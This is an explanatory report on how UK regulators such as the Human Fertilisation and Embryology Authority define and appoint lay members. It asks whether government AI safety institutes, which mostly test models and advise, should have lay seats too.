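# Lay members on bioethics and technology regulators, and whether AI safety institutes should have them

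## Lay seats and AI safety institutes: the background

A lay member sits on a committee or board but does not belong to the profession or industry it oversees. Many of the bodies that oversee medicine, law, embryo research, gene technology and the use of health records must by law give some of their seats to lay members, and on a few, lay members must outnumber the professionals.

The United Kingdom has strict rules on lay membership of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose permission is needed to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body. *Schedule 1 The Authority* to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bars doctors from serving as chair or deputy chair. It also bars anyone who has worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or who has taken part in decisions to fund research on them. People from these groups do sit on the authority,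 but they must make up fewer than half of the other members. In July 2026 the chair was a lawyer and her deputy was a former television documentary maker, according to the HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*.

Since 2023, governments have set up AI safety institutes to test the most advanced AI systems and study their risks. Should these institutes have lay members too?

The comparison is appealing because in both fields a small group of experts judges risks that everyone else would bear. Its main weakness is that most AI safety institutes, unlike the HFEA, cannot refuse permission. A lay member of a body that grants or refuses permission shares in that decision. It is less clear what a seat at a testing laboratory would give an outsider, or whether the laboratory would have a decision-making body to join.

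### Regulators, licences, advisory committees and arm's-length bodies

A regulator is a body with legal authority over an activity that other people carry on. It may write rules, inspect premises, impose fines or bring prosecutions. A licence is a legal permission without which an activity is unlawful, and many regulators issue few of them. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety in Britain, lets most firms start work without its permission, then inspects them and prosecutes those that break the rules. A licensing body requires applicants, such as fertility clinics or laboratories, to make their case before they start, and each decision has a definite date, a file and people answerable for it.

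Under the 1990 Act, a member of the HFEA who has a direct or indirect interest in a licence must disclose it and, unless the authority has provided otherwise, stay out of the decision. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no legal effect. The rule applies to lay and professional members alike, and it deals with a different problem from the rule about who may be chair. It covers a doctor whose own clinic is up for renewal, but it doesn't prevent a committee from being made up entirely of doctors who have no stake in the clinic.

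An advisory committee gives its opinion to someone else, who then decides. Its influence can be large, since few ministers like to overrule a panel of specialists in public, but whoever receives the advice remains legally responsible for the decision. A single regulator can have both an advisory committee and a body that decides. The HFEA has a Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee, whose chair in July 2026 was Tim Child, an associate professor of reproductive medicine at Oxford. A professional may chair this committee, which provides some of the HFEA's professional knowledge, but may not chair the authority itself, which holds the power to license.

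The last basic term is "arm's-length body", which the Cabinet Office uses for three types of public body that differ in how close they are to ministers. The UK government's guidance to departments, *Public bodies*, defines a public body as a formally established, publicly funded organisation that delivers a public or government service without being a ministerial department. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, legally remains part of its department. A non-departmental public body, such as the Health and Safety Executive, is outside the department and works within a strategic framework that ministers set. A non-ministerial department, such as the Food Standards Agency, is staffed by civil servants but has no minister of its own. Many public bodies have their own boards and chief executives, as the Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out, and some are funded by user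 fees and receive no public money directly.

Regulation is a standard reason for keeping a public body at a distance from ministers. The UK government's 2006 guide *Public Bodies* gave regulatory functions as its example of work for which a non-departmental body is the right model. The reasoning is that a minister facing an election is the wrong person to decide whether a particular clinic keeps its licence. Distance is a matter of degree, though. The HFEA is not a servant or agent of the Crown, but the Secretary of State appoints all its members, for up to three years at a time, and can remove any who prove unfit.

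Once ministers step back, the obvious people to run a regulator are those who know the field, but many of them have worked in it, expect to return to it or have friends there. This creates a risk of capture, in which the regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. Lawmakers have tried lay seats as one remedy.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Most advise but have no power to permit or forbid the systems. The UK opened the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. The British body became the AI Security Institute in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Its American counterpart is now the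 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a change that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls recent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the British institute as "not a regulator" and not responsible for decisions to release a model. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri observed that it still had no legal power to make companies share their models. The American centre works through voluntary agreements and standards and is meant to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Unlike most of these bodies, the European Commission's AI Office also enforces rules, those of the EU AI Act for general-purpose models, but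 it does not license the models.

The British institute differs from the HFEA in its position as well as its powers. It calls itself a research organisation within a government department on the web page that carries its directors' letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It therefore lacks the separate legal existence and prescribed membership that Parliament gave the HFEA. Anyone proposing a lay seat for it has to explain first which board or committee the seat would be on.

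The institute's powers and tasks could both change. In a House of Lords exchange of June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that the developer Anthropic had released a model although the institute had found ways round the model's safeguards before the launch. The peer asked the government for a statutory power to delay or prevent launches, which would turn a testing body into something close to a licensing body. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a different change: the institute would publish details of new international standards for other governments to discuss. It only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations. Setting a standard is a weaker act than refusing a licence, but it involves judging how much risk is acceptable, and people usually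 want lay members for such judgements.

### A lay seat and its near neighbours

Lay members are full members of the body. They read the same papers as the professional members, who work or have worked in the regulated field, and take part in the same discussions and votes. Most laws define lay members by an exclusion test, which lists the jobs and interests they must not have or, in some cases, must never have had. Lay members may know a great deal about another field, as the lawyer who chairs the HFEA does.

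Lay seats are easily confused with other ways governments seek outside views, the most familiar of which is public consultation. In the summer and autumn of 2005, the Department of Health asked the public about possible changes to the law on human reproductive technologies, and it later published a summary of the comments, according to the UK government's plans for reform. Anyone could respond, but the department framed the questions, and respondents had no vote and no further part once they had sent in their views. A lay member of a licensing body, by contrast, helps decide one application after another and shares the blame if a decision turns out badly.

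The founding paper of the British AI institute listed, among the tools the institute might research, platforms for gathering collective input into how AI models are trained and how their risks are assessed. Such consultation could reach far more people than a committee, but they would remain outside the institute, supplying material for others to use.

A citizens' assembly goes further, because its members meet, hear evidence and argue with one another. Organisers choose them by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, brought together 99 members of the public under a Supreme Court judge. Among other questions, it considered the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended a change that voters approved in a 2018 referendum. Being chosen by lot gave the 99 members a claim to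 represent the public that lay members cannot make, since a minister or an appointments panel picks lay members, generally from among people who applied. But the assembly advised on a few large questions and then dissolved, and it never had to decide whether a particular laboratory could go ahead on the evidence in its file.

The third arrangement close to a lay seat is a seat for an interest group. When ministers fill the board of the Health and Safety Executive, they must by law choose some members after consulting employers' organisations and others after consulting organisations that represent employees. These members are openly drawn from the two sides of industry so that the sides bargain inside the regulator instead of lobbying it. A trade unionist on such a board may have spent thirty years in the regulated industry. A lay member, by contrast, has no group to report back to and is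 supposed to judge for the public.

In practice, the line between a lay seat and an interest-group seat can be thin. The 1990 Act bars doctors, people who have handled embryos and funders of research from chairing the HFEA, but its list does not include patients. A fertility patient who campaigns for more treatment on the National Health Service would pass this test, because it excludes people for their occupations and financial ties, not their opinions. Some rules on gene technology instead explicitly call for a community member who brings the view of people living near the regulated activity or affected by it, which gives the lay seat some of the character of an interest-group seat.

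Of the roles similar to that of a lay member, the independent expert matters most for AI. In 2023 the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an academic and one of the best-known AI researchers, to chair a group of leading AI academics that would write an international report on the state of the science of advanced AI. Such experts can be independent of the companies whose products they assess, which is valuable, but they would not count as lay under the embryo law because AI research is their profession. Similarly, research ethics committees, which must approve research on people before it starts, often need an unaffiliated member, someone with no tie to the institution whose research is under review. A scientist from another university can fill that place.

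A government can promise and deliver independent scrutiny of AI without appointing any lay members. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office sought international agreement on four guardrails, one of which was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Such checks address the worry that companies judge the safety of their own work, but not the separate worry that the whole field, inside and outside the companies, shares assumptions about which risks are worth running. If lay seats have a purpose, it is to address this second worry. The case for them on AI bodies depends on whether the worry is justified and whether a lay member could do anything about it.

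### Lay seats since the 1970s

Lay members existed before this chronology begins, but most of the modern rules on them came after the first experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. Most of the steps listed are British.

- **1976, gene research:** The UK government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, with members for the public interest alongside the scientists.
- **1978, gene research:** The US National Institutes of Health told local biosafety committees to include people from outside the institution.
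- **1990, embryo research:** Parliament, twelve years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, passed the Act that created the HFEA, which began work in 1991; the UK government gives both dates in the foreword to a later draft bill.
- **2004, human tissue:** Under *Schedule 2 The human tissue authority* to the Human Tissue Act, at least half the members of a new authority must have no professional interest in its field, past or present.
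- **2007, law:** Parliament required a lay majority on the new Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales.
- **2009, medicine:** The General Medical Council, which registers the UK's doctors, moved to equal numbers of lay and medical members.
- **2013, health data:** The Confidentiality Advisory Group, with lay members among its number, began advising on the use of patient records without consent in England and Wales.

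## Who counts as a lay person, and how lay members are appointed

Any law that reserves seats for lay people must distinguish them from professionals. Parliament has done this differently for almost every body, so the same person can count as lay on one regulator and as a professional on another.

### What each law excludes

Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, whether someone counts as a professional depends on their present and past work. The professional groups include anyone who "is, or has been" a registered doctor, even with provisional or limited registration; anyone who is or has been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body; and anyone who has been directly concerned with commissioning or funding such research, or took an active part in a decision to do so. The Act's paragraph on appointments doesn't use the word "lay", but the regulator's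 own *Standing orders* (HFEA, 2026) define a lay member as someone who has never belonged to any of these groups. A cancer nurse is therefore lay, but a family doctor who retired thirty years ago is not, even if they never treated a fertility patient.

The Legal Services Act 2007 defines a lay person in its schedule on *The Legal Services Board* as someone who has never been authorised to do work reserved by law to lawyers, such as conducting litigation. The schedule lists the excluded occupations, including barristers, solicitors, notaries, licensed conveyancers, legal executives, patent attorneys and people authorised to manage compensation claims. This definition excludes a solicitor who left practice decades ago but includes a law firm's finance director who never qualified, even though legal fees pay her salary. The chair must be lay and, while in office, must not do paid work in reserved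 legal activities, claims management or immigration advice.

The Human Tissue Act 2004 has no such list. Under its schedule on *The human tissue authority*, a person's lay status depends on whether they have, or have had, a "professional interest" in any activity that the authority oversees, such as the storage and use of human tissue. The schedule does not define that phrase. A broad phrase can cover people whom a list would miss, but the minister has to decide whether, for example, a hospital chaplain who sits with bereaved families at a mortuary has a professional interest in what happens there.

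Lay members of the General Medical Council must never have been on the medical register, and they must not hold qualifications that would entitle them to apply to join it. The second rule excludes, for example, a medical graduate who went straight into banking. The osteopaths' regulator has equivalent rules. Nurses meet both requirements, so they can count as lay members.

Until 28 April 2026, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* defined lay members of the research ethics committees that review drug trials as those who were not expert members. Experts included health care professionals, people with qualifications or experience in running clinical research, and former doctors and dentists, but not former nurses, so a retired nurse could be a lay member once her registration had lapsed. Since then, under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment)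 Regulations 2025*, a lay member is someone with no "formal qualification related to, or professional experience in" clinical research or healthcare. The Health Research Authority, which runs England's ethics committees, now classes retired nurses as professional members in its guidance, *REC member roles and designations*.

### Expertise, affiliation and money

The word "lay" can mean that a person is not an expert in the field, has no tie to the organisations under review, or has no money at stake. People often meet some of these conditions but not others. A retired embryologist who has sold her shares is independent in the ordinary sense, but under the 1990 Act she is still a professional. An investor with his savings in a chain of fertility clinics counts as lay, provided he has never been a doctor, handled embryos or helped to fund research on them.

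An office manager at a drug company can count as lay for one body but not for another. The Health Research Authority counts managers and administrators in pharmaceutical companies as lay if they are not involved in delivering research. The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, tests for affiliation as well as expertise, so it refuses lay seats on its advisory group for women's health medicines to anyone whom the industry employs, directly or indirectly.

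Most of the statutes cover financial interests in separate disclosure rules, like the HFEA's, rather than in the definition of "lay". The Cabinet Office's *Governance Code on Public Appointments* (2025), which sets the rules for ministerial appointments, allows a candidate with a potential conflict of interest to take a seat if the department can manage it.

The 2026 change weakened the affiliation test for lay members of ethics committees. Under the 2004 Regulations, a full meeting needed at least one lay member who had never been a health care professional and had never led or worked for a health service body. The new rule requires one lay member, and the Health Research Authority's examples of lay people include managers in the National Health Service (NHS). An NHS manager could now be the only lay person present when a committee considers a trial in NHS hospitals.

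### Six hard cases

The table applies the wording of each law to six people. The answers for ethics committees also draw on the Health Research Authority's guidance.

| Person | HFEA | Legal Services Board | Human Tissue Authority | Ethics committee for drug trials, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired ward nurse | Lay, unless she worked with eggs, sperm or embryos | Lay | Depends on whether her work involved regulated uses of tissue | Not lay |
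| Commercial lawyer | Lay | Not lay | Lay, though acting for tissue banks could change that | Lay |
| Former patient | Lay | Lay | Lay | Lay |
| Professor of bioethics | Lay, unless she helped decide on embryo research grants | Lay, unless she has also qualified as a lawyer | Unclear | Lay |
| Director of a patient charity | Lay, unless the charity funds embryo research | Lay | Probably lay, unless the charity funds or uses tissue | Lay, if not involved in delivering research |
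| Paid business adviser to the regulated sector | Usually lay | Lay, if never authorised | Probably not lay | Lay, if the advice does not concern running research |

A professor of bioethics is hard to classify because her subject is the committee's own work. British ethics committees have long accepted such people as lay, and the 2004 Regulations specified that qualifications relating only to ethics did not make someone an expert. In Japan, the national register used in *Structural characteristics of research ethics committees in Japan*, as it stood in June 2024, records scholars of the humanities and social sciences separately from "public representatives". The Japanese categories suit anyone who wants lay seats to go to the general public, while the British rule suits those who mainly want people from outside medicine.

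Whether a professor counts as lay depends on the body. In July 2026, one member of the HFEA, the embryo regulator, was a professor of medical law and ethics and a non-practising barrister. Her published career suggests that she counts as lay there, but as a barrister she would almost certainly fail the Legal Services Board's test.

A charity director who has ever approved a grant for embryo research permanently fails the 1990 Act's test, even if the grant was small and she has since left the charity.

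The 1990 Act is weakest on paid advisers. Someone who writes advertisements for fertility clinics depends on them for income, but isn't concerned with keeping or using embryos in the ordinary sense of the words. Patient support work is a less clear case. Another member on the HFEA's July 2026 list declared freelance patient support work for a London clinic, but the list doesn't mark which members are lay. The Human Tissue Act's looser phrase covers advisers better, since selling services to a sector looks like a professional interest in it.

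Guidance can also broaden a definition. The Health Research Authority treats healthcare assistants as lay, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes people with professional experience in healthcare.

### From advertisement to appointment

In spring 2026 the government sought one lay and one professional member for the HFEA. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Member* (2026), the advertisement for the posts, gave this timetable:

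1. **27 April to 26 May:** candidates applied with a CV, a supporting statement and a declaration of outside interests.
2. **5 June:** a panel consisting of a departmental official, the HFEA's chair and an independent member was due to compare the applications with the published criteria. Ministers then had to agree the shortlist.
3. **By 25 June:** the panel was due to finish the interviews, in which it also asks about conflicts of interest, and to report to ministers on who was "appointable".
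4. **After the interviews:** ministers could meet the candidates, choose among those whom the panel had approved, or appoint nobody and run the competition again.

The advertisement described a professional as someone who is "a registered medical practitioner" or currently works with embryos. A retired doctor could easily have thought he was eligible for the lay seat, although the Act would have barred him from it.

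Under the Cabinet Office's code, ministers at a minimum define the role, agree the panel and make the final choice. The Institute for Government notes that the previous code expected them to take part at every stage. Panels must not rank candidates unless ministers ask. A minister may appoint someone the panel rejected, after consulting the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who independently regulates the process. The Institute for Government found two attempts to do so. The Commissioner objected both times, and neither appointment went ahead.

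The code expects departments to fill a member's post within three months of the closing date. In 2024–25, they took an average of 212 days to fill a public appointment, according to the UK government's *Public Appointments Data Report 2024-25* (2025), partly because the 2024 general election froze some appointments.

The Department of Health and Social Care's applicant pack, *Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026), offered £7,883 a year for three days a month, or about £219 a day. Ministers may renew a member's term, but members serve more than two terms or ten years only in exceptional cases. Members are office holders, not employees, so they have no right to redundancy pay. The chair's post, which the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) advertised in July, pays £47,360 for three days a week.

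At the Human Tissue Authority, whoever appointed a member can remove them for missing six months of meetings without permission, or for being unable or unfit to serve. A chair who acquires a professional interest in tissue automatically loses office, but an ordinary lay member who does so stays on the board, because the Act requires the minister only to maintain the balance of the board as a whole.

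### Who does the appointing

Ministers appoint the members of the HFEA and most of those at the Human Tissue Authority. The Lord Chancellor appoints the Legal Services Board's ordinary members, and the Privy Council appoints the General Medical Council. These appointers are all outside the regulators, but the regulators still have influence. The HFEA's chair sits on the selection panel and, under the standing orders, appraises the members. Ministers consider performance when deciding on reappointment, so members who want a second term have a reason to stay on good terms with the chair.

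Ethics committees need far more people than ministers could easily appoint. The Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy* covers about 900 unpaid volunteers on 64 committees in England, with 20% turnover, or about 180 replacements a year if that rate is annual. Under the authority's *Terms and conditions*, members serve for up to five years and may be offered up to five more. The authority does not sponsor the trials, so it has little to gain from a compliant committee. The MHRA is a closer comparison for the advisory group mentioned above, because it chooses people who will advise on medicines it regulates. It pays lay members £200 a meeting and appoints them for two years initially, which may be extended to four.

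Some institutions choose the outsiders who review their own research. The Health Sciences University's *Expression of Interest* invites members of the public to apply for unpaid lay seats on the university's research ethics committee, which meets about five times a year. Applicants email the university a short summary of how they meet its criteria. The people the university picks may be lay by any definition, and the lack of pay limits their dependence on it. But they still owe their seats to the institution whose staff they judge, which an exclusion test can't change.

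### Who holds the seats

There were 3,915 ministerial appointees on 31 March 2025. The government's figures combine lay and professional members, and only 50 to 58% of appointees had given their sex, ethnicity, disability status or location. Of those who had, 52% were women, 13% came from an ethnic minority, 4% declared a disability and 62% were based outside London and the South East. In 1996–97, 34% of appointees were women, according to the Commissioner for Public Appointments' *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

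Figures on class and schooling are much less reliable, since only 18% of appointees answered those questions. Of those who did, 67% came from a professional background and 27% from a working-class one, and 17% had mainly attended a fee-paying secondary school. People from working-class backgrounds made up 30% of applicants in 2024–25 but 24% of those appointed. According to the report, each stage of selection covers a different group of candidates, so the gap doesn't show that panels turned working-class applicants away.

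Figures for ethics committees count lay members separately but don't show their backgrounds. The Health Research Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies* reports that more than 280 of over 900 members are lay, and that lay people hold about a third of chair and vice-chair posts. The Authority's *Increasing diversity of perspectives in our work* reports that only about 1% of all members are under 30. It also puts members' unpaid work at more than 76,000 hours a year, or about 90 hours each, which must deter many people with young children or long working weeks.

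The HFEA's published biographies are more informative about occupations. In July 2026, the members who appeared to pass the exclusion test included the chair, a lawyer; her deputy, a former documentary maker; a retired bishop; a sociologist of fertility treatment; an adviser on health data; and the professor of medical law. None had a manual or clerical job.

### Professionals from other fields

This pattern supports the common-sense objection that lay seats go to professionals from other fields. The HFEA's 2026 advertisement required both lay and professional candidates to have a strong career record "at a senior level". Under the Cabinet Office's code, by contrast, departments should emphasise ability over previous experience. Lay membership can even become a career. The HFEA's deputy chair had already served on the boards of the Human Tissue Authority, the Legal Services Board and the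 Gambling Commission. Someone with that career may know little about embryology, but she knows a great deal about regulators and depends on the people who appoint their boards for her next post.

The reply is that the exclusion test exists to prevent capture, and a bishop or a commercial lawyer can serve that purpose because neither has a career in fertility medicine to protect or former colleagues in the clinics. Board experience also helps, because members have to question senior staff and read long files, and a newcomer may find it hard to contradict a professor of medicine.

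That is a good answer to the charge that such members aren't independent, but it doesn't make them representative of the public. A board of senior people from several professions can still share assumptions about money, risk and how far to trust institutions, and excluding people by occupation won't screen those out. The 1990 Act's paragraph on appointments doesn't require seniority, and the Health Research Authority recruits teachers, parents and retired people to its ethics committees. A department that wanted a bus driver on the HFEA could start by rewriting the person specification, although the driver would still have to fit three days of work a month around shifts.

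## Lay majority and lay chair at the UK's embryo regulator

The rule that no doctor may chair the HFEA began with a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The government set up the committee in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and asked it what policies and safeguards should apply to the new techniques. The Department of Health and Social Security published the committee's findings, usually called the Warnock report, as the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

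### What the Warnock committee recommended

Six of the committee's sixteen members were doctors, including two obstetricians, and another member, Anne McLaren, ran a research unit on mammalian development. The other nine included a theologian, a barrister who also sat as a judge, two social workers and the chairman of a Welsh health authority, who had qualified as a nurse and midwife. The committee already had a lay chair and a majority from outside medicine and science, although no rule required either.

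In arguing for lay members, the committee accepted that doctors would still decide whether a treatment was likely to work and that scientists should not face undue restrictions. But both groups work within a moral and legal framework that society sets, and the committee thought the main purpose of regulation was to protect the public. It therefore wanted a licensing authority independent of the government, health authorities and research institutions.

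The authority would need to understand the science, so the committee wanted "significant representation of scientific and medical interests" among its members. It also recommended "substantial lay representation" and said that the chairman must be a lay person. It gave two reasons: the questions were mostly about the public interest, so the authority was "not exclusively, or even primarily, a medical or scientific body", and the public had to be confident that no sectional interest had undue influence over it.

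The first reason is about who is entitled to settle a moral question, and the second is about trust. Neither depends on lay people spotting mistakes that experts miss. The committee didn't define a lay person, and "substantial" need not mean a majority. Parliament later defined the term and required a lay majority.

The committee called the licensing authority by far the most urgent of its 64 recommendations, because none of the others could have any practical effect without it.

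### The fourteen-day limit

The committee's best-known recommendation was that nobody should keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time spent frozen. How it chose that limit helps explain why it wanted lay people on the regulator.

Expert bodies had proposed several time limits for embryo research. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins, and the British Medical Association preferred 14. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians wanted research to stop when the embryo would have finished implanting in the womb, between the 11th and 13th days. Some groups wanted it to stop when implantation begins, at about six days. Another argument was that only the capacity for pain mattered, which would have allowed research for about three weeks.

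The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage is more important than another, but it thought that "some precise decision must be taken" to allay public anxiety. It chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a heaping-up of cells that is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper, appears at about day 15. Identical twins cannot form after that stage, so the committee treated it as the start of the embryo's development as an individual. Scientists could say when the streak appears, but the committee had to judge its moral importance for itself.

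Three of the 16 members opposed all experiments on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee split nine to seven in favour of allowing it.

Sorting the signatures by occupation gives rare direct evidence of what lay members do. Two of the seven doctors and scientists opposed creating embryos for research, as did five of the other nine members. If those nine had decided alone, the recommendation would have gone the other way by one vote. The numbers are tiny, and ministers had chosen the members to cover many professions and religious traditions, so the split can't be attributed to occupation alone. Still, the members from outside the field were more cautious on the question that divided the committee most closely.

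Legislation took another six years. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, with a lay chair and other lay members. The 1990 Act put the research limit into law. The HFEA cannot license anyone to keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, and the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the 14th day at the latest. Only Parliament can change this limit.

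### The composition rule and its arithmetic

Schedule 1 to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* went further than the committee had asked by barring professionals from the deputy chair's post too. It also requires the Secretary of State to ensure that "at least one-third but fewer than half of the other members" are professionals. At least one of them must be or have been a doctor, and at least one must have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body.

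The fraction applies to the members other than the chair and deputy. In a 14-member authority, that leaves 12. At least a third but fewer than half of those 12 must be professionals, which means four or five, so nine or ten of the 14 must be lay. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes.

| All members | Members other than chair and deputy | Professional members | Lay members, with chair and deputy |
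|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 or 5 | 9 or 10 |
| 16 | 14 | 5 or 6 | 10 or 11 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 to 8 | 12 to 14 |

Lay members outnumber professionals by at least three, whatever the size of the authority, because professionals must be a minority of the ordinary members and the chair and deputy chair must both be lay. The rule also protects the professionals, since a minister who distrusted fertility doctors could not reduce them to one or two on a body of 14.

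In January 2026 the HFEA had as many professional members as the law allows for its size. *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 21 January 2026* (2026) records 14 members present, nine lay and five professional. If all 14 voted, the five professionals would need three lay members to vote with them to win. Two would be enough if one was the chair, who has a casting vote in a tie.

The Act controls who is appointed but not who attends meetings. Lay members still outnumbered professionals at the March and May meetings. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026) list nine lay members and four professionals, and the minutes of 20 May, published in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), list eight and four.

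Under the HFEA's standing orders of June 2026, a third of the members make a quorum. Five are therefore enough for a body of 14, and all five could in theory be professionals. If professionals are in the majority when the quorum is counted, the chair "may decide that a particular vote or decision cannot be taken". The chair can also let it go ahead, and the chair's decision is final.

### How a decision passes through the Authority

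The lay majority rule applies to the full Authority, which takes few of the decisions on individual clinics and laboratories. The Authority decides policy, the code of practice for clinics, the budget and the fees, and delegates most other decisions. The table shows the main bodies under the HFEA's standing orders.

| Body | Who votes | What it decides | Lay rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Authority | All members | Policy, code of practice, budget, fees | Lay majority and lay chair, by law |
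| Executive Licensing Panel | Three members of staff | Most treatment licences and routine renewals | None |
| Licence Committee | Three to seven members | New research licences, serious incidents, suspensions | None in the standing orders |
| Statutory Approvals Committee | Three to five members | Embryo tests for new conditions, mitochondrial donation, harder import and export cases | None in the standing orders |
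| Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee | Three to six Authority members | Advice on science, and which processes clinics may use | None, but at least one voting member needs clinical or scientific expertise |

The Licence Committee decides whether a laboratory may start research on embryos. An inspector writes a report and a recommendation, and the laboratory can normally comment on them before the committee reads them. The committee must be satisfied that the research needs embryos and that it is necessary or desirable for one of the purposes the Act allows, such as learning more about serious disease. Members who are present may not abstain, and if the vote is tied, the committee does not grant the licence. If the committee intends to refuse a licence, it must first give notice. If the laboratory objects, a different committee, normally made up of people from outside the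 Authority, hears the objection.

Graham James, a retired bishop, chaired the Licence Committee in 2026. All the items at its meeting on 7 May concerned research, and two had come back after the committee put off a decision and asked for more information. James told the Authority about the number of eggs and embryos that some projects need. A lay chair can press that kind of question as well as an embryologist can, but it takes an embryologist to judge whether fewer eggs and embryos could give the same result.

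Outside experts advise but do not vote. The scientific committee has at most six voting members and may have up to 11 expert advisers, so the advisers can outnumber the voters. A legal adviser attends every Licence Committee meeting, and a scientific adviser may also attend. If the committee rejects their advice, it must record its reasons and send them to the applicant. Lay members can therefore overrule an expert, but this requirement makes it hard to do so on a hunch.

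The two committees that take the hard cases have no lay quota. The chair of the HFEA appoints their members and could in principle have three professionals approve a treatment. Most Authority members are lay, so most committees will probably have a lay majority, but this isn't guaranteed. If the HFEA picked five members at random from nine lay members and five professionals, professionals would be in the majority about one time in five. The chair chooses deliberately, which should make this less likely, but the outcome still depends on her judgement. A professional may also chair a committee, as Frances Flinter, a clinical geneticist, did at the Statutory Approvals Committee in 2026.

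The Authority looked at this committee in March 2026, after the committee's workload had risen by 24% in a year. One option was to co-opt extra members. According to the HFEA's minutes, members thought the mix of lay and professional people worked well, valued having Authority members take these decisions, and rejected the option. They were judging their own work, but they chose to keep the arrangement even though co-opting members would have been an easy way to share the workload.

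They accepted another, under which simple requests to import or export eggs, sperm or embryos could go to the staff panel from June 2026. Under the existing standing orders, officials who are unsure whether a case belongs to the panel or the Licence Committee should presume that it goes to the panel. A regulator can therefore have a lay majority at the top and still make many decisions on which no lay member votes. The HFEA counted 134 licensed centres at the end of 2025, and unpaid or part-time members probably could not read every file.

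It is hard for outsiders to learn whether lay and professional members vote differently. The Authority usually aims for consensus, and its minutes normally leave out speakers' names and individual votes, though members can ask for their own vote to be recorded. Recordings of the meetings are public, but they don't cover private sessions. The signed dissents of 1984 are better evidence on this point than the HFEA's minutes.

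### Mitochondrial donation

The longest test of the system has been mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. Faults in these genes can cause severe illness and early death. The treatment moves the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer), or moves both parents' nuclear DNA just after it (pronuclear transfer). The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

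The 1990 Act originally ruled this out. In 2008 Parliament amended it so that ministers could permit the techniques by regulations, which both Houses would have to approve. Several stages followed:

1. **Scientific review, 2011 to 2016:** the HFEA convened a panel of scientists, which reported four times. It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but it asked for further experiments before anyone used them on patients.
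2. **Public dialogue, 2012:** at the government's request, the HFEA ran workshops, a survey, open meetings and a consultation. In March 2013 it told ministers that there was general support for allowing the treatment under strict safeguards.
3. **Parliament, February 2015:** the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.
4. **Policy, December 2016:** after the fourth scientific review, the full Authority agreed that clinics could begin cautious use. A clinic in Newcastle received its licence in 2017.
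5. **Patients, from 2018:** the Statutory Approvals Committee decides each application for a named patient.

By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients. That month the Newcastle team published its first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven of the 22 women who had pronuclear transfer had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. The level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was 95 to 100% lower in six of the babies than in the fertilised egg before the transfer, and 77 to 88% lower in the other two. The highest level in any newborn's blood was 16%, well below the levels at which disease usually appears.

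All eight children were healthy at birth. One later had a disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors treated successfully, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away. These results are encouraging, but data from eight young children cannot show whether the remaining faulty DNA will increase with age or what will happen in the next generation.

Lay members of the HFEA voted twice before any patient came forward, on the advice to ministers in 2013 and on the decision to proceed in 2016. Parliament made the moral decision between those votes. Both times the HFEA moved in the direction its scientific panel indicated, so the case is not an example of lay members resisting experts. However, this lay-led body took five years over a treatment that patients badly wanted without a public falling-out between scientists and the regulator. Parliament deserves some of the credit, because its vote settled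 the moral question for the HFEA.

The committee also considers patients' interests without reserving a seat for them. When it considers whether a genetic condition is serious enough to justify testing embryos, it reads an independent expert's review and a report from Genetic Alliance, which brings together charities for people with genetic disorders. Applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in 2025–26, according to the HFEA's papers for July 2026.

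### Reviews of the Authority and the case for law reform

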